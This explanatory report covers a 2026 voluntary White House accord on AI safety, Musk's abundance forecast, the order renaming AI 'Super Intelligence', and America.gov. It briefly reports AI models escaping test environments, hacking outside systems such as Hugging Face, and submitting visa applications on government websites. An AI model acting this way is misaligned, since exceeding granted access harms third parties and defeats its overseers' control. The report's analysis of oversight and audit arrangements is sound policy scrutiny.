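He does not expect humans to control something thousands or millions of times cleverer than they are, but he thinks it will leave them alone, much as people do not manage the daily lives of chimpanzees in the jungle.

The comparison isn't very comforting, because people have cut down much of the jungle without any ill will towards chimpanzees. Musk's argument from curiosity gives a reason why an AI might keep humanity alive, but much less reason why it would make everyone rich, as his age of abundance requires. An AI that merely left people alone would not build them houses or perform their operations. Machines would do that only if people controlled them or if the machines wanted to.

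### What Musk stands to gain

Musk would profit from the future he predicts, because SpaceXAI sells the Grok models and Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. Semafor wrote that a high income for everyone was the least he could do, given how much he would make when his robots started replacing human workers.

Musk told Isaacson that AI confined to screens would add at most 20% to 30% to the world economy, or about $30 trillion a year, and that robots would add far more. By his estimate, then, most of the abundance would have to come from robots, which Tesla hopes to sell. He has said that Tesla's Optimus robot could eventually perform surgery, so his medical claim also involves Tesla's robots. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package that could bring him shares worth about $1 trillion, and one of its targets is the delivery of a million robots.

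Investors' expectations affect Musk's fortune well before any robot performs an operation. SpaceX shares opened at $150 when they began trading in June 2026, which added about $180 billion to his wealth in a day and took it past $1.1 trillion, according to Fortune. People who buy SpaceX or Tesla shares are paying partly for the future they expect, and Musk's predictions help shape that expectation.

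Musk sells robots, so he has a motive to predict an age of robots whether or not he believes in it. That makes his forecast weaker evidence than the same forecast from somebody with nothing to sell. He already had this motive when he spoke to Sunak. Tesla had announced its robot in 2021, and his company xAI, now part of SpaceX, presented Grok two days after the conversation.

Musk's investments in robotics do not show that his forecast is wrong. He may have invested because he believed it, in which case the investments are a sign of sincerity. He also knows more than most people about what his engineers can do. And some of his statements, such as his warning of a 20% chance of annihilation, go against his interest, although investors can also take such a warning as a sign that the product is powerful.

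There is more reason to doubt Musk's dates than his general direction. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none in 2020. Marinescu's view of his forecast about work, that he was right about the direction but too confident about the timing, also fits his robotaxi forecast.

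## The voluntary safety accord

Before Musk spoke of abundance, he had signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a document about keeping AI under control. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) describes it as one page long, while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts two pages because the signatures are on a separate page.

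Seven people signed the accord: Trump, Musk, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google. Some reports give Musk's company as xAI and others as SpaceX, its parent. Nvidia is a slightly odd signatory, since it mainly sells chips and the accord concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the lunch, but neither company signed.

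Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It's almost like a constitution". House Speaker Mike Johnson called it voluntary, which is legally accurate. As Mascellino notes, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump's signature doesn't change that, and all the duties in the text fall on the companies.

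Under the accord, a company's own staff, its directors and an auditor it chooses check its work. The only commitment involving rivals is a promise to meet regularly and agree on safety standards. Musk talked about companies "grading each other's homework", but the accord contains no such arrangement.

### The four layers

The accord is based on the principle that each company is responsible for the safety of its own technology, and it lists "four layers of controls and audits". Banks have a similar system, in which the staff who take risks have controls to follow, internal reviewers check that the controls work, outside auditors check again, and the board of directors oversees everyone.

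In the first layer, a company's own engineers monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend, during both training and deployment. The accord gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what to look for. Companies also have to stop their models from hacking or getting into technical systems "in unintended ways", a phrase Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes from the text.

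At least three of the six companies had already failed at this. Mascellino lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, as well as incidents at OpenAI and Meta. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that leading laboratories already had such guardrails, which had failed to contain the model behind the attack on Hugging Face.

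The accord calls for "robust" controls but does not define the word. It also does not specify the level of capability at which a model becomes too dangerous, or what a company must do when a model reaches that level. The results of the monitoring go to the board committee that is the fourth layer.

For the second layer, each company has to "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. This team also reports to the board committee. The accord doesn't list the team's powers, which could range from writing a memo to stopping a release. It also doesn't require the reviewers to be separate from the people who built the controls, though the checks would have little point if they weren't.

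This gap matters because of a New York Times report about OpenAI, published on the day of the lunch. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the newspaper found that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, people at OpenAI could already see the danger, and another internal team would have helped only if the executives had been obliged to act on its warnings.

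The third layer brings in an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work. The company chooses this auditor and presumably pays it, as with financial audits. But a financial auditor has to follow professional standards, and a listed company must publish the auditor's opinion with its accounts. The accord has no auditing standard, minimum level of access, timetable or duty to publish. It also doesn't define "independent", so an auditor that earned most of its income from one AI company might still qualify.

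The companies could have named a standard. Deutscher mentions one that the startup AIUC released in 2025, with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of Fortune 500 firms.

Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with what they find. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces most of the text, shows that the committee is part of each company's own board. The accord doesn't define "independent", but an independent director of a listed company is normally someone who neither works for the company nor has significant business with it.

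Zuckerberg brought up boards of directors himself when he described the accord to reporters. He holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace any director who opposes him. A committee is likely to be more independent at a company without a controlling shareholder.

The reports go only as far as the committee, and the accord gives the government, the public and the other signers no right to see them. This fits poorly with the accord's stated aim of giving customers and the public confidence in the technology, which Zuckerberg also stressed, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Huang said that day that "safety is how trust is earned", but people who cannot see the audits will have to trust the companies without that evidence.

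### If an auditor finds a danger a week before release

Suppose an outside auditor discovers that a model due for release in a week can guide an amateur through making a chemical weapon.

The auditor would need some luck to find this. Under the accord, auditors are supposed to assess a company's controls, which they could do by reviewing procedures once a year without examining the unreleased model. The audit might also take place a month after the release.

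The accord helps once the auditor has the finding. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the internal team must ensure that the company fixes the problem. An executive who kept the finding from the directors to launch on time would clearly be breaking the accord. But the accord sets no deadline for the report, and the committee's next meeting might be several weeks away.

If the committee does meet in time, it has to ensure a remedy. The company could delay the release and retrain the model. It could also add a filter that blocks questions about chemical weapons, launch on schedule and promise to improve the filter later. The auditor may think the filter is easy to get round, but the auditor has no vote. The accord does not require a company to hold a model back until the remedy works.

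The company could even release the model unchanged. That would break the accord, but The News International notes that the text states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The auditor could warn others only if its contract with the company allowed it, and that contract might well include a confidentiality clause.

The government might not find out before the release, because the accord doesn't require companies to tell it anything. Companies can voluntarily give it early access to models through a framework under the June executive order. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticises that framework's secrecy. Even with early access, the order's test wouldn't catch this danger, because it covers only cyber capability.

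California's law on frontier AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, goes further than the accord. It requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, which is a small sum for these companies but more than the accord provides.

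The accord would add a written record that the directors had received a warning. Under American company law, shareholders can sue directors who ignore serious warnings. This gives a committee some reason to be careful before the launch, although any lawsuit would come after the harm.

### The commitments of July 2023

Of the six companies in Trump's accord, all but Musk's had already signed voluntary commitments under the Biden administration. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight such commitments to the White House. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reported that eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM, Adobe and Palantir. Apple followed in 2024.

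| | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven at first, eventually 16 | Six |
| Outside checks | Independent experts help to test models before release | An independent auditor assesses the company's controls, at no set time |
| Information for governments | Companies share information on managing risks | None |
| Information for the public | Companies report what their models can do and where they fall short | None |
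| Board of directors | No role | An independent committee receives the reports |
| Penalties | None | None |

The 2023 commitments would have been more useful in the chemical weapon example, because they called for outside testing before release and included biological and cyber dangers in that testing. They also covered labelling AI-generated content and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, among other matters the new accord leaves out. The accord is stronger on organisation, because in 2023 companies did not promise to make anyone inside the company responsible for checking that they kept their commitments.

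Their record of keeping those promises is mixed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A low score can mean that a company did the work without disclosing it, which is quite plausible for security. But the public could not tell whether a company had done the work, and will not be able to under the accord either.

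The commitments also served only briefly as a basis for law. Biden's order of October 2023 went further than the commitments, but Trump revoked it. The commitments did not depend on that order, and nobody formally cancelled them. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, the month before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, still counts them among the existing building blocks of a safety framework.

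### Critics and defenders

The accord's critics included Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, and Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under Barack Obama. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

A penalty would do little good unless the accord also set some outside standard for companies' controls. If Congress passed the accord word for word and attached a large fine, a company could still comply by writing weak controls and hiring an auditor to confirm that they operated as the company intended.

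Others attacked Trump's phrase "morally binding". A Newsweek commentary, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), argued that morality was perhaps the last word anyone would associate with corporate boardrooms. The criticism is fair, but the phrase somewhat understates the legal risk to companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has used that power against firms that broke their own published privacy policies. A company that advertised outside safety audits but never commissioned any could face the same action. The FTC would have to choose to bring the case, though, and its chairman helps run the government's side of the accord.

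Supporters disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu reads this as a claim that the job was done. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", but he still promoted it, saying that by working with the president "we can win safely".

Their main reply to the critics comes from the accord itself, in which the signers wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they were committed to the steps whether or not a law required them. On this view, the accord puts the steps in place without waiting for Congress and gives lawmakers a structure that the largest companies have already accepted.

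Companies that have already hired auditors and formed committees have less reason to fight a law that requires them. But the clause, which Basu calls a "vague reference", has no date and doesn't commit any signer to support a bill. The accord can also make a law less likely, since an administration that doesn't want to regulate can point to it whenever somebody proposes one.

By November it was clear that the accord's supporters wanted very different things from that clause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined legislation for frontier companies with five main elements:

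- mandatory risk assessments
- testing by outsiders
- evaluators who work inside the companies
- a government power to block risky training
- a wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei still opposed a general pause. The accord has voluntary and much looser versions of the assessments and the outside checks, but nothing like the wait or the power to block training. These two would be the hardest for companies to accept, because they could make a company fall behind its competitors. They also bear most directly on recursive self-improvement, the danger Amodei had stressed in September.

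According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", repeating a charge he had made in September. He had praised the same companies for taking responsibility voluntarily. Sacks seems to think that rules mainly protect large companies from small ones, which would make the two positions consistent. Amodei's proposals target frontier companies, which weakens this criticism but doesn't remove it, since a newcomer that caught up would face the same requirements.

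### Rivals in the same room

The promise to meet regularly is the part of the accord most likely to raise legal questions, though it may sound like the mildest. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Anyone injured by such an agreement can sue for three times the damage.

Chatbot subscribers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Their theory is that customers paid for products that would improve more slowly because the rivals had agreed not to race.

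The weak point in an antitrust case would be proving an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need facts suggesting that competitors agreed to act alike, not just evidence that they did. An executive who posts "Dario is right" has endorsed an essay, which isn't obviously the same as agreeing with competitors to slow down.

Eleven days later, all four defendants signed the accord and promised to hold meetings. The suit came first, so it cannot have been about the accord, but the plaintiffs' lawyers could now cite it. It would not help them much, because it sets no limits on training, releases or prices, and a company could comply fully while developing AI as fast as it liked.

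The risk lies in what the companies might agree at the meetings. Competitors in many industries set safety standards together, and courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. The six could probably agree legally that every model should pass a test for help with chemical weapons. But an agreement that nobody would release a stronger model before the spring would limit what customers can buy, and a good motive might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already chosen competition.

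Musk's idea of grading each other's homework could also help companies coordinate without ever saying so. To grade a rival's safety work properly, a company would need to see its unreleased models, which would reveal the rival's plans. The accord's use of outside auditing avoids this problem.

The president's signature doesn't protect anyone from antitrust liability either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and tolerated their scheme to support petrol prices, but the Supreme Court said that only Congress could grant them immunity. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collected experts' views on the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption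 but welcomed guidance from regulators.

In practice the federal government is unlikely to sue over these meetings. The FTC is one of its two antitrust enforcers, and Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that Trump picked the agency's chairman to help lead his new AI task force. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue, which probably gives the companies a reason to keep officials at the meetings, limit themselves to safety tests, and leave the question of pace to Congress.

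### From October to December

The accord did not name anyone to ensure that the companies complied. According to Deutscher, Trump said after the lunch that he was considering a ten-person safety committee. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

The task force almost immediately had an incident at Anthropic to deal with. On 9 October the company disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to government agencies, during tests and internal use. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that a model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman, and that this prompted the task force's first "action". The task force told AI companies to report such incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence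 Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

The accord doesn't require companies to report incidents, and within two weeks the government had started to fill this gap by instruction rather than by law. A presidential task force cannot by itself fine a company that fails to report an incident. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported on 15 October that the task force had formally adopted its charter. The 120 days in Stan's headline would end in February 2027.

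On the day of Gold's report, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six people from METR much the same access as its employees. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

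OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements go well beyond the third layer of the accord, mainly because the outside evaluators can publish. In the chemical weapon example, METR's staff at Anthropic could put their finding in a report that the company could not suppress. OpenAI could ask for the report to be delayed, and a week would be enough to release the model first. Neither arrangement lets the evaluators stop a release.

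Amodei and Altman had both promised to let outside evaluators in before the lunch, so the accord should not be credited with those promises. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have presented its evaluators as the auditor that the accord calls for, though they probably could, because the text allows an "auditor or evaluator". The other four signers, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, do not seem to have announced anything comparable.

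The first steps that clearly belong to the accord came on Thursday 3 December, when officials from the task force met all six companies. Clayton's three vice chairs attended, among them Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, and so did Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. The White House published the resulting commitments that evening, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

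| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of directors meet and check that the company is keeping the accord |

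The accord includes all four layers and now gives them dates, an improvement on a document that had none. The commitments are still voluntary. They also applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, although both companies already had evaluators inside.

The deadlines are less strict than they appear. A company meets the December deadline by hiring an auditor, and as Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. An auditor who started on 1 January might have no minimum standards to check against until the end of that month, and those standards will be internal. The White House says only that each company "will aim to" have a board committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

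The same meeting dealt with a more urgent matter, the weaknesses that AI companies had recently found in some of the cryptography that protects data. The officials and companies repeated the government's view that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". So the government and the companies now at least use the meetings to discuss particular dangers, although the accord had not provided for this.

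By 6 December, with 25 days left to hire an auditor under the accord, none of the six seems to have named one. They did not commit to publishing the auditor's name or findings.

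## The orders on "Super Intelligence" and America.gov

Since 29 September, Trump's renaming order has required federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", or SI. The order is binding, unlike the accord, which is a voluntary commitment and cannot make a company hire an auditor.

Order 14434 is titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of WIRED's report, Trump signed it at the lunch, which would put the signature before Musk's self-correction. Trump had tried out the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to vote. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence". The only other option was "superior intelligence", so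 followers could not vote to keep "artificial intelligence".

### What agencies have to do

The main duty requires agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, public communications, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes. It applies to the "maximum extent permitted by law", as the law firm Wiley notes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), so an official who has to repeat the words of a statute can still do so. Agencies have no deadline, so a federal web page that still uses "AI" breaks no rule, as Inside the Suits' online log of the order's progress, *The government stops saying AI* (2026), points out.

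Under a stranger clause, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting". This probably means little more than that officials should not use the terms themselves. Read literally, it might let a clerk ignore a letter that asks about AI, but the order gives way to the law, and the Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to look for any records that a requester reasonably describes. A request for "your records on artificial intelligence" meets that standard.

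Existing regulations, presidential orders, contracts, grants and other documents keep their wording, so the June order on early access to models still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

The White House's own pages are less careful and apply the new term to earlier policies. Inside the Suits found that the fact sheet for the order refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" of March 2026 and to the Biden administration's "SI policies", names that nobody used at the time. The government's new site, the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, lists a July 2025 order on exporting the "American SI Stack". The order's title uses "American AI Technology Stack", so a search of older federal documents for the new phrase will miss it.

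### A lunch forecast can be Super Intelligence

The order gives "Super Intelligence" the same definition that federal law gives artificial intelligence in 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3). Congress wrote that definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which was part of a defence law of 1 January 2021, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Trump had vetoed the defence law, partly because it renamed military bases, but Congress overrode him.

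The definition covers any "machine-based system" that, for objectives people have set, can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under the statute, such systems take in data from machines or people, use automated analysis to turn it into a model, and use the model to suggest information or action.

A program could recommend how many lunches the canteen in a federal building should cook. It uses past sales and the number of people who had entered the building by 9 am on those days to calculate that the canteen sells about 40 lunches for every 100 people. If 650 people have come in this morning, it recommends 260 lunches.

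The program runs on a machine and serves an objective set by people, to feed everyone without throwing food away. It automatically turns data into a model, makes a prediction, and influences a real environment, the kitchen. It therefore meets the definition and now officially counts as Super Intelligence. Its method, fitting a line to past data by least squares, dates from 1805. A formula the cook typed into a spreadsheet by hand probably wouldn't qualify, because nobody automated the analysis.

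The canteen program can only count lunches, so it is nowhere near superintelligence in the technical sense. A week before the order, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was taking over an existing technical term. The official name now differs from the technical one only in spelling, which nobody can hear in speech and even specialists miss in print. The summary at the top of *AI by any other name?* (Dickey), a lawyer's analysis for a privacy professionals' association, gives the government's new term as one word, "superintelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) does the same.

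### Is the new name more accurate?

The administration argues that "Super Intelligence" is a more accurate name. According to the order's opening section, today's frontier systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence, and they do more than imitate or automate parts of human thinking. The fact sheet adds that the old name suggests mere copying. On 4 December Trump said, "It's not artificial, it's super."

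The historical part of this is doubtful. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the old name in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. He and his co-authors conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and they wanted to find out how machines could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Their ambitions were large, though they badly underestimated how long the work would take.

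The order's reasons are about frontier systems, but its definition also covers the canteen program.

The name "Super Intelligence" is false for most of the software it covers, because it implies that the software is exceptionally capable. "Artificial intelligence" also covered both the canteen program and the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it meant only that somebody had made them.

Industry usage offers better support for the name. Meta has called its main AI laboratory Meta Superintelligence Labs since 2025. Guy Zidkia, who runs mylo AI, told Giella that the government's choice "acknowledges the direction" of a change already under way. On this view the name is a forecast that will fit more models as they improve, but it still won't fit the canteen.

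Other critics focus more on Trump's motives than on his accuracy. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Orwellian Effort To Force A ‘Mandatory’ AI Rebrand* (2026) attributes the campaign to power, politics and personal profit. The political motive is the most plausible, because AI was unpopular that autumn and a new name might avoid some of the old one's bad reputation. But Trump also renamed the Gulf of Mexico, which had no image problem, so he may simply like renaming things.

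### Where the two meanings collide

On 23 September, six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. They used "superintelligence" to mean one type of AI, whereas a ban on "Super Intelligence" as the government now uses the term would also cover software such as spam filters.

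A court would apply the definition in the ban itself, so the ban probably wouldn't cover spam filters. Confusion over the term is more likely to do harm earlier, while people are deciding what to support. On 6 November Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". His own order defines the term to cover a broad class of software, much of it mundane, but in the technical sense it means machines that their makers may be unable to control. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, recently warned that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of superintelligence "1000x smarter" than people. A voter who hears both men could easily think they are disagreeing about the same technology.

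In procurement, the new name mostly causes paperwork problems. If an agency asks for bids to supply "Super Intelligence" that sorts benefit applications, a frontier model and a simple statistical program at a hundredth of the price could both meet the description, but a competent buyer would specify the required performance anyway. Contractors have to use both terms, because their internal rules, state laws and international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI, all use the old name. Dickey and Wiley both raise this problem. A sentence in the contract saying that SI means AI would solve most of it.

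Diplomacy is harder because the other side also has to accept the wording. In November 2026 Voice of America, the federal government's international broadcaster, ran the headline *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An American official knows that "military SI" means any AI that armed forces use. A reader in Beijing or Berlin could think it means only machines cleverer than people, which no army is known to have, and conclude that the promise doesn't yet apply to anything. Conversely, if other countries proposed a treaty against superintelligence, American officials using their own terminology would take it to cover nearly all AI.

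### The definition that was due in November

The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to send the president draft legislation defining Super Intelligence, with any changes to the existing definition of AI. By the same date, he also had to recommend how to use the new definition across the government.

No draft seems to have become public by 6 December. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order requires him to report to the president, who need not publish the draft. Wiley expected it to build on Kratsios's speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September, in which he praised the technology's economic and scientific promise and opposed new international bodies to govern it. The speech indicates his politics, but not how he would distinguish Super Intelligence from other software.

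He had roughly two choices. One was to keep the definition and change only the words. Congress would then have to amend many laws, including the 2020 act and the CHIPS and Science Act, without changing what any of them does.

Or he could reserve the name for the most capable systems, which would bring it much closer to its technical meaning. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, seems to favour a similar approach. He wrote on 1 December that Congress would not say SI unless it meant a frontier language model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". But a narrow definition would leave the canteen program with no official name, since agencies may no longer call it AI. The administration would have to bring back "AI" for everything else, which would undo most of the order.

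Neither draft would have good prospects in Congress, where members still use the old name. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes, among other bills, a draft called the SAFE AI Act. One of the Act's three sponsors, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican.

### Who uses the name

The White House was slow to follow its own order. On 2 October, the day the order appeared in the Federal Register, Inside the Suits checked AI.gov and found 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence". By 29 October, the same address led to a page titled SI.gov, which did not use "AI". The White House's main menu had changed from "Lead the World in AI" to "Lead the World in SI", though one link to "AI.Gov" remained.

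New bodies and programmes used the name from the start. One was the Super Intelligence Force. According to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), it would also include Vance and Bessent. SI.gov advertises a "Presidential SI Challenge" for schools, with Melania Trump as its public face.

Other government agencies use both "Super Intelligence" and "AI". The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the main voluntary American guidelines on AI, announced that it "is working to update its communications". Giella found that the State Department, on its page about Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain, calls the initiative its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. When the Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", half of the 12 projects from its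 Office of Science had "AI" in their names, including MAESTRO, the Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization. Giella judges that officials have mostly complied, which seems right for headings and press releases.

On 30 September, the day after Trump's order, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using the term artificial intelligence "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology" in Washington.

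Companies are free to ignore the order, but some executives quickly followed it. The next day, Michael Dell titled a product announcement "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence". Musk wrote on X on 2 October that "Super Intelligence (fka AI)" was acing accounting tests. The "fka" stands for "formerly known as" and may be a joke. WIRED complained that billionaires who had talked about AI for years went along meekly, and that their silence let Trump claim their approval.

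Trump has put more pressure on the press than on anyone else. The Korea Times' *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that on 8 October he wrote that people who still said "artificial intelligence" would be "THE ENEMY", without naming any consequences. On 27 October he asked when The Wall Street Journal would switch to "Super Intelligence", and promised to ban the old term officially "in all relevant documents, and everything else". A month later, on the day Kratsios's draft was due, he attacked the Fox News host Shannon Bream for saying "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence", and added that Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, "will soon be making that term mandatory".

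Inquisitr's *Trump says SEC's Paul Atkins will make 'Super Intelligence' mandatory* (2026) notes that the SEC regulates financial markets and has little or no power over broadcasters. The agency could perhaps try to require the term in the reports that listed companies file, but free-speech law and its own enforcement against exaggeration would make that difficult. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the agency had violated free speech by making companies describe some products as not found to be "conflict free". In 2024 two investment advisers paid the SEC a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had overstated their use of AI. Making firms call ordinary forecasting software Super Intelligence would require a bigger exaggeration than some that the agency punishes.

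So far the threats seem to have strengthened resistance, including on the right. National Review, a conservative magazine, called the campaign preposterous and saw it as an authoritarian turn (Wright, 2026, *Trump’s Push to Rename AI Becomes a Free Speech Issue*). Fox News hosts vowed to defy Trump, according to *Trump Demands 'Super Intelligence' Mandate* (Charles, 2026).

The courts limit how far a president can punish people for their choice of words, but he can apply pressure without a law. In February 2025 the White House shut Associated Press reporters out of the Oval Office because the agency kept writing "Gulf of Mexico". The agency sued and won a first ruling that April, but in June an appeals court let the White House keep most of the restrictions while the case continued.

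### America.gov

A separate order covers America.gov, the website Trump launched on the morning of the lunch. According to Open Magazine's *Artificial No More, Donald Trump Renames AI ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), the order directs agencies to bring their major public services onto the site so that people can find information and services in one place. AI is supposed to make those services easier to reach and to cut bureaucracy.

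In 2000 the government opened the site now called USA.gov as a single starting point for its services, but it mostly sends visitors on to the right agency. America.gov is more ambitious. A woman whose husband has died may have to deal with Social Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the tax authorities, each with its own forms. A chatbot could tell her which payments to ask about, while a full portal could also let her apply for them all in one place.

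The second job is much harder than the first, for legal as well as technical reasons. If the site filled in her forms from records the government already holds, it would have to comply with the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts how agencies share personal records, and with a stricter law that keeps tax returns confidential. An executive order cannot waive either law. A chatbot that only answers general questions avoids this problem.

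America.gov's answers have to be right, though, because users bear much of the risk if they are wrong. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a former Navy welder had asked government staff how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. They gave him an out-of-date answer, he earned too much, and he lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court ruled against him because bad advice from an official cannot entitle anyone to money that Congress has not authorised. A company may have to pay for the same mistake. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. A pensioner who lost payments after following similar advice from America.gov probably could not recover them.

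## How the administration described the benefits of AI

When Trump launched America.gov, he told the audience at the Mellon Auditorium that AI, the technology behind the site, would be "bigger than the industrial revolution". He doesn't seem to have said who would benefit, and no official gave a full account of the benefits that day. Most of that account can be put together from the day's remarks, the White House's website and older policy papers. They describe people gaining from AI mainly by working, whereas Musk's universal high income would go to people whether or not they worked.

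### The "Golden Age" event

Secretary of State Marco Rubio made the most concrete promise that Rugaber and colleagues report from the "Golden Age" event. He said Americans could soon use America.gov to apply for a first passport entirely online. They now have to visit a processing centre in person. The change would be convenient, though it would save each applicant only one trip, and it will be easy to check whether it happens.

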